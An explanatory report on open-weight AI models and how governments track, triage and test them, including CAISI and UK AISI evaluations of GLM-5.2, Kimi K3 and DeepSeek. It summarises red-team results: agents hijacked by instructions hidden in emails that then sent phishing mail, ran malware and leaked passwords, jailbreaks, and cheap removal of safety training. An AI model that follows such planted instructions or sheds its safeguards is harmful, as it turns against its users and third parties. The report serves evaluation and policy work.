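# Open-weight AI models and how governments can keep pace with them

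## Open-weight models and why governments fall behind them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Developers in China and the United States release notable new open-weight models every few weeks, and the best are only months behind the world's most capable models. Public bodies want to know what each release can do so that they can use the good ones and act on any that prove dangerous, but they work through budgets, contracts and laws that take from one to several years.

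### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model, the kind of AI that writes text and computer code, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, or trillions in the largest models. The weights start out random. During training, the model works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer a little more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming habits and a good deal of reasoning ability. Training accounts for nearly all the expense of making a model, and the resulting files can be copied for almost nothing.

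Someone else can therefore continue training a model after its developer stops. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually uses far fewer examples and changes the model's behaviour or adds a skill. AI Singapore, a national research programme, worked with Alibaba to build a model for the languages of Southeast Asia from the company's open-weight Qwen, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily. The screen maker BOE also built a model for its factories on Chinese open-weight models. Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish their weights, has more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, according to its autumn report, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

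Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on computers that the user owns or rents. The difficulty depends mostly on the model's size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 27 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, which is common, they take up about 14 gigabytes, so a good laptop can run the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion class. At the same compression, its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and running it requires a cluster of specialised chips. Anyone can download either model, but most people would have to rent hardware to run the larger one.

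### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Customers of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models send a request over the internet, and the company runs the model and sends back only the answer.

Open-weight and open-source models are different, though newspapers often call both open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by a researcher who builds such models, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the model or study how it was made. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, meets that standard, as does a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Full openness is rare among better-known releases. Mozilla checked sixteen in August 2026,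 and none came with the account of its training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Some developers release part of their data, such as Nvidia, which publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

Most weights also come with a licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and resell the model freely. Other developers attach conditions. Under Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million. Lambert points out that courts have not yet tested many of these terms. A licence also gives the developer only grounds to sue people who break it, not a technical means of stopping them.

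### What publication changes

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers. Staff or automatic filters can look for users planning cyberattacks and suspend their accounts. If users find a way around the safeguards (the measures against misuse, whether trained into the model or placed around it), the developer can fix the flaw once for every customer. The developer can also switch the model off.

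Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all four powers over the copies that people download. A self-hosted model sends no data back, so the developer cannot see what users are doing and has no accounts to close. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. Withdrawing the model from Hugging Face does not affect copies already downloaded. Hedlin (2026), who supports open weights and wants the US government to fund more of them, adds in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the trained-in safeguards with little effort.

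Companies that host open-weight models have some control over their use, because they can monitor traffic and refuse customers. Many people use the models this way. According to People's Daily, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens through a single marketplace, OpenRouter, in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026. But a customer refused by one host can try another, or download the model and run it on a rented server. Developers can act reliably only before release. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

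Users gain much of what developers give up. A hospital or tax office that self-hosts a model need not send its records to an outside company, and Hedlin counts this among the main attractions for businesses and researchers. It can fine-tune the model to its own forms and vocabulary. It also gets stability. The provider of a closed model may alter or retire it, and then everything built on it needs testing again, whereas weights on a disk stay as they are. (They stay as they are when someone finds a flaw, too. Installing the fix becomes the user's job.)

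Lower cost is the benefit people cite most often. Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarized by Phoenix, puts the price of leading open models at about a tenth of the price of the best closed ones for some uses. One example is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. But that comparison is based on a test of designing web pages in one attempt, which GLM-5.2 won. These are also prices for a hosted service. An agency that runs the model itself pays for chips, electricity and staff even when nobody is using it.

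Independent research may matter most to governments. Outsiders can prompt a closed model but cannot inspect its internal workings. With the weights, a scientist can examine and alter those workings, and can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Lambert's list of open-weight models that researchers have relied on runs from Meta's OPT in May 2022 to Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

### From Stable Diffusion to Kimi K3.1 Pro

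Open release reached the general public in August 2022, when the London company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Its filter against sexual images was a separate piece of code, which users soon learned to delete. Meta released LLaMA, a text model, in February 2023. It meant to share the weights only with researchers who applied for them, but within about a week somebody had posted a file-sharing link on a public forum, and the copies spread too widely to recall. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to both businesses and researchers. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming. Eight of the nine models that follow R1 on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight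 releases are Chinese; the exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Chinese developers still led in late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro opened as a paid service on 23 October, with the weights promised by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them on Hugging Face on 5 November. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) observed that no model headed for open release had ever scored so well against the frontier (the most capable models of the day). It scored 55 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. American companies have also returned to open weights. Reflection AI introduced Beam on 5 October, and Thinking Machines introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. On 1 December Amazon announced Ergo, and Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert and Brand,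 2026), Lambert called Ergo the best American open-weight model in a while, though he placed it below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The pacing problem

Lambert's timeline is strictly selective, with 18 entries between February 2023 and August 2026, or about one every eleven weeks. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index that grew out of Lambert's newsletter, lists 817 notable models from 270 organisations. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, but that number exaggerates the difficulty of keeping up, because most are little used. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技), relays Hugging Face's finding that 85.6 percent of the models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A government has to keep up with the few that matter, and those have been coming faster. Beam, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Inkling 2 Small, Ergo, Nemotron 4 Super and a new version of DeepSeek's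 V4.1-Flash all appeared within about eight weeks, from 5 October to 1 December 2026.

Budgets move more slowly. By the autumn of 2024, US agencies were preparing their requests for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2025. Congress did not approve funding in time, and much of the government stayed shut until 12 November 2025. Any official who requested money in that round to study open-weight models did so before R1 existed. Seven of Lambert's 18 models, including R1, came out between the autumn of 2024 and the day the government reopened.

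Procurement rules took longer. In mid-October 2026, about 21 months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting the company and its models in federal civilian purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, noted that the order left unclear whether it also covers models that other companies have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its output, as Nvidia has done with Nemotron. Not all of the 21 months went to drafting, and governments can act quickly when the measure is narrow. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices eleven days after R1 came out. But an app ban does not tell a purchasing officer which models are acceptable inside a product.

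Legislation takes longest. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before Stable Diffusion was released. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models such as the later LLaMA and R1, and legislators added them before passing the act. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, more than four years after the proposal.

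Some of this delay is justified, because hearings and votes give the public a say. A law covering a whole class of models also doesn't need to change with every release. Delay does the most harm to decisions about a single model, such as a safety test or a purchase, because a better model may have replaced it by the time the decision is made. Even a change in terminology takes time. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies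 were still using the old term.

Public bodies have the best chance of keeping up in testing, and the United States and Britain each have a specialist organisation for it. The American one, CAISI, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). The Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 it took the name CAISSI to match the president's order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign models.

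The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, measuring their skill in hacking, chemistry and biology and the effort needed to get past their safeguards.

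## Tracking new releases and choosing which to test

A public team can fully test only a handful of the hundreds of notable open-weight models, so most of its work is deciding which ones to test. Even UK AISI tested an average of only about 15 systems a year in its first two years.

### NTIA's plan

The US government had the outline of a system for this in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so. NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments.

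NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. It also argued that a ban would stop researchers from gathering more evidence, since they learn about open models by working with them.

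NTIA instead wanted the government to monitor AI models, much as Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had urged in 2021. Agencies would collect evidence by running their own tests, paying for outside research and, where the law allowed, requiring audits. They would then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. If the evidence crossed a threshold, they would restrict access to certain models or address the danger elsewhere, for example by controlling the sale of materials.

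The plan's most useful idea is that tests of closed models show what open-weight models will probably do later, because closed models usually reach a new level of ability first. NTIA called the time between the two, known as the capability gap, the "policymaking runway". It told agencies to measure this gap because a restriction does the most good before anyone can download a model with the new ability.

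An appendix works through one risk, a model that helps somebody build a weapon. Officials use a grid to rate how much training the person would still need, from a specialised doctorate to none, and how hard the materials are to get, from licensed sellers to a local shop. If the person needs a doctorate and heavily regulated supplies, the suggested response is to do nothing. If a master's degree and unregulated specialist supplies would be enough, the suggested response is to restrict either that class of models or the materials. NTIA meant the grid only as an illustration and left the real thresholds to the agencies that know each risk. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

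President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, about six months after the report came out. NTIA had only made recommendations, so no agency had to continue the work. CAISI does some of the collecting through its tests and its assessments of foreign models. NTIA had also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights are released. But MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that the administration's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, both American and Chinese, and that the public knows little about the programme.

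### Keeping watch with a small team

A small team can collect much of the information on new releases from public sources. Hugging Face lists each model's upload date, licence and recent download count. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a substantial share of the models on such sites descend from a fairly small number of base releases, as fine-tuned versions, merges (blends of several models' weights) or quantizations (compressed copies). The team can group these models by base model and track each family.

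Past downloads help the team guess how far a new release will spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* comes with a weekly download history for 851,000 models on Hugging Face, from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 2.2 billion downloads. If a developer's last three models spread quickly, the next one probably will too. But the counts miss downloads made outside Hugging Face. The French company Mistral, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so the team also has to follow developers' announcements. The counts also don't show whether people use the models they download. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges, nobody has a good picture of how far open models spread or what people do with them.

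Public indices of general ability, such as Artificial Analysis's, spare the team a lot of preliminary testing. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a new index of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, on which open-weight models did worst. But a model's overall rank depends heavily on how much each part of an index counts. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy, then recalculated the ranking for six purposes, such as healthcare and writing code. Among the top 15 models, 27 percent of pairs swapped places when the purpose changed. A health ministry and a cybersecurity agency could reasonably draw up different shortlists from the same data.

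For each model on its list the team needs a short record. NTIA named ten things to consider:

- the number of weights
- the computing power that went into training
- the training data
- the design and training methods
- the range of tasks
- specific harmful uses
- how many people and organisations use the model
- abilities that nobody trained it for
- test results
- the kinds of data it handles, such as text, images or genetic sequences

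The base model, the licence and the dates on which the service and the weights appeared belong in the record too.

Size is the easiest of these to find, but it is a poor filter by itself. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on a number of tests with about a ninth of the weights, and that some biological design tools have only a few hundred million weights. Many of the biggest models also need two size figures, because they use only part of their weights for each token. The largest Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights but uses 95 billion for each token, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The total determines how much memory a user needs, and the number used per token determines how much computation.

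### What developers' own reports leave out

Developers often publish safety tests with a release. These are the quickest source on dangerous abilities, but most are weak. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests largely suit closed models and miss the risks particular to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" practices (PE1 to PE4) and compare them with how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four practices, and most met none.

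*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which publishes leading open-weight models, describes what testing an open-weight model involves. It recommends that developers fine-tune a copy of their model to be as dangerous as possible before release. It also recommends giving auditors the weights and comparing the model with what existing tools and closed models already offer. Ordinary tests, in which the tester types a question and reads the answer, show only the minimum that an attacker could get out of the model.

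OpenAI did most of this for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. It trained a copy to do harm in biology, chemistry and hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that even this copy did not reach the company's "High" danger level. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the altered copy. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One urgent recommendation was to run further checks on a test called ProtocolQA. Results had already passed the baselines on the other three biology tests, so the danger rating depended heavily on ProtocolQA, which the rating alone did not show.

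Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes similar work on Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. That standard is sensible for one release, but it permits more risk as existing models improve. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases.

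An agency that relies on such reports should therefore check which version of the model the developer tested before looking at the scores. A high refusal rate in the published model is little evidence of how a copy trained to stop refusing will behave. If the developer tested no such copy, the agency should record the risk as unknown, not low. Judging by the RAND result, it will have to do this for most model families and run the missing tests itself on the few that matter. Some developers may test more than they publish, so it is worth asking them. The problem extends beyond weapons and hacking. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of 186 developer reports and 183 later evaluations, found uneven coverage of bias, privacy and environmental costs.

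### Sorting two releases from 2026

Tse and colleagues propose setting the level of testing by how a model compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, models level with them would get a standard set of tests, and models well behind them would get a light check. A public agency also has to consider how many people can run a model privately, because a weaker model may do more harm if far more people can run it. The table applies five criteria to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

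| Criterion | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely rank among open models | At or near the top: 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the closed leader | Probably well below the largest models |
| Gain in a dangerous domain | Plausible. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the training data, which needs checking | Unlikely overall, but possible among models that run on a laptop |
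| Expected spread | Wide through hosting companies, with few private copies | Very wide: Hugging Face has more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen |
| Ease of running | Needs a cluster of specialised chips | Runs on a good laptop |
| Notice before the weights appear | Twelve days between the paid service and the promised date for the weights | Little needed, since the team can run it the day it appears |
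| Decision | Full test | Short test first |

A model gets a full test if it is likely to rank among the top three open-weight models, or if there is good reason to expect a gain in hacking or in weapons-related biology or chemistry. How widely a model spreads and how easy it is to run determine which model is tested first, and can justify a short test of a weaker one. When work can start depends on how much notice the team gets. The team should not simply add up points for these factors, because a popular but harmless model could then take the testing slot of a dangerous one that few people have heard of. It also has to consider the dangerous domains even when a model ranks low, or it will miss models such as the small biological design tools, which don't appear on general indices.

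Kimi K3.1 Pro qualifies for testing on rank alone. The team could start with the paid service and switch to the weights when they are released. The model's size limits private misuse. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest models lies mostly with well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. But one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified weights, and then others only have to download them or find a company willing to host them.

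Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai did more than delay the weights of GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A government team among those partners could have started testing early. It would also have had reason to put the model on its list in advance, because The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* had described the previous version, GLM-5.2, as only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability, and the leading open models as far behind on safety.

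Whether to test Qwen3.8-27B is a harder decision. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a forum discussion, uses the earlier Qwen3.6 27B for dull programming work and likes it partly because it needs close supervision. This is one person's experience with an older version, but it does not suggest record-breaking hacking ability. Still, people can run the new model at home, where no hosting company can monitor how they use it. A short test against the best existing models of similar size would show whether it lets them do anything new. If it clearly does, the team should run the full test.

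### Where tracking fails

A test result applies only to the version that the team tested. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, removing a model's safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, and nobody has to evaluate the altered copy before people use it. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Many are easy to find by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". No agency can test them all, but it can strip the safeguards from the original model and use the result as a rough guide to the altered copies. Unlabeled copies are harder to trace. Developers can hide a fingerprint in the weights, but Tse and colleagues note that these signals are difficult to preserve once anyone can alter the model.

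People also train old models to do new things. *OSReward* (2026) compared models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. After further training for this job, a model with only nine billion weights matched the average closed model and beat all the other open-weight judges. This skill is harmless, but somebody could train a small model in a dangerous skill the same way, and a team that looks only for new base models would miss it. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in training, tools or form of release. Developers know when they have made such a change, but an agency may never hear about an outsider's changes, so it should retest the most popular older models at regular intervals.

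Developers' benchmark scores can mislead governments that are deciding which new releases to test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working through a computer's command line, *Beyond Passing Tests* lists 90.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.2 for GLM-5.3, with the closed Claude Opus 5 at 89.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. The developers used different harnesses (the software that passes commands between a model and a computer), so the scores are not comparable, and a gap of two points doesn't show which model is better.

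Popular benchmarks also become less useful over time. By September 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, had reached 97 percent, and OpenAI had stopped reporting its own results in February. When developers move to a new benchmark, an agency that depends on their figures can no longer compare new models with older ones. It can avoid this by keeping a small set of its own tests and running them on every shortlisted model with the same harness.

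## Testing a downloaded model

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of how a government tests an open-weight model, because CAISI published most of the details in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing on 8 July and announced the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

### Setting up the model

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers instead of using a paid service from Z.ai or another company. Hosting companies can add filters or change settings, and CAISI warns that tests run through them may give different results, especially on safeguards. Self-hosting also keeps private test questions away from developers, who could otherwise train their next model on them.

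CAISI then had to choose a numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each weight. Lower precision makes a model smaller but can also make it slightly worse. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), a separate test by a security company, lists the model's size as 750 billion weights. That comes to about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half as much at 8 bits. CAISI picked the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers.

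CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for the remaining settings, such as how long the model may reason and how much randomness goes into its choice of words. It then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), and got matching results. This step catches set-up errors, which can make a good model look weak. On the mathematics tests, for example, CAISI used a short instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out the answer, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. But the two repeated tests consist of written questions, so matching scores are weaker evidence that the model can run commands and use other tools properly.

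For tasks with many steps, CAISI put every model in the same simple harness.

### GLM-5.2's scores

The table compares GLM-5.2 with three closed models on seven of CAISI's nine ability tests. Anthropic announced one of the closed models, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
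| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in a browser engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
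| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

All four models get nearly everything right in the bottom two rows, so those rows barely separate them. The gaps are widest in hacking and on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

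CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

### Measuring skill at hacking

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far a model can exploit software flaws that have already been found and fixed. It uses 41 flaws from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. For each one, the model gets the flawed source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. It then tries to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Known flaws matter because many people are slow to install updates. The test does not measure whether a model can find new flaws.

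Lee and Brumley divide up to 16 flags per flaw into five levels. At the lowest level, the model only has to make the engine run the faulty code. At the next, it has to trigger the fault, for example by crashing the program. It then has to gain some control over memory inside the engine's protective sandbox, and after that over memory outside it. At the highest level, it has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, which is known as arbitrary code execution. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit of this kind. A grading program awards the flags using secret values that change on every run, so a model cannot earn one by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

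CAISI's percentage is the share of available flags that a model captured, so GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% does not mean that it took over the browser engine in a fifth of the tasks. In Lee and Brumley's own tests, eight public models usually reached the faulty code, but none achieved arbitrary code execution in the standard set-up. Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws.

The Last Ones tests whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack. UK AISI built it as a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. A human expert would need about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It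 did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

Real companies are harder to attack than the simulated network. It has no staff or software defending it, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that realistic tests now need people defending the systems, which makes the tests more complex and expensive to build.

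The two institutes ran both tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out as a service on 16 July 2026. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later and updated it on 12 August. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

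Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. This matters more than the average for judging danger, because an attacker can try repeatedly and may need to succeed only once. If the true success rate is 10 percent, ten more attempts have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. On a real network, failed attempts might also alert the owner.

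### The combined scale

CAISI combines its test results into a single number with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions, then estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. A model that solves tasks which most others fail gets a high ability score. The chance that a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d*, both in points, is:

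p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50 percent chance of success. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and every extra 400 points of ability multiplies them by ten. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, so 400 more points raise the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. A model that already solves a task 90 percent of the time has little room to improve, and another 400 points takes it to about 99 percent.

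CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and gave it 800 points, compared with 749 for GPT-5.4 mini, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Only differences between scores in the same report are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary and CAISI recalculates the scale as it adds models and tests.

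CAISI turns the scores into a time gap by finding the date when American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

The scale is useful for comparing models that have not all taken the same tests. CAISI also used it to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them. But the formula assumes that a stronger model is more likely to solve every task. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking breaks that assumption, and its overall score then depends on how much weight each subject gets. In April, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. More weight on mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.5, would probably have made the gap look shorter. CAISI calculates a separate scale for hacking, which helps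 agencies that care mainly about cyberattacks.

### Hijacking and refusals

An AI agent that reads someone's email may come across a message containing instructions from an attacker. If it follows them, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI tests for this by hiding instructions in the invented emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office, then checking whether the model carries them out. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

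DeepSeek's models had done much worse a year earlier. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and four American models on 19 benchmarks. It also ran the DeepSeek models from their weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. An agency that wants to use a model as an assistant should give this result at least as much weight as the model's hacking skill.

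CAISI's announcement of those results quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI reports to his department, and one of its tasks is to assess the state of international AI competition. That is a reason to read the individual results as well as the headline. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, whereas in 2025 it had reported that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best.

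The last group of tests covers safeguards. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. It also tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Even the most effective one helped only a little, and jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. In the 2025 tests, by contrast, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

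When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused. The tasks call for working exploits without mentioning a crime, and a security researcher could make the same request. Kimi K3 also attempted such work despite its safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded those answers on compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

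All these results are for the model as Z.ai published it, with its trained refusals intact, so they measure only how hard it is to misuse the model by prompting. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed. A good score is still useful because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies.

### How test results can mislead

A model may fail a test because the testers stopped it too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by UK AISI researchers, gave frontier models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that already allows a lot of work, nearly doubling the limit added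 0.3 points. The hacking puzzles were among the clearest cases of stopping too early, because all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a fixed limit can also hide progress between generations.

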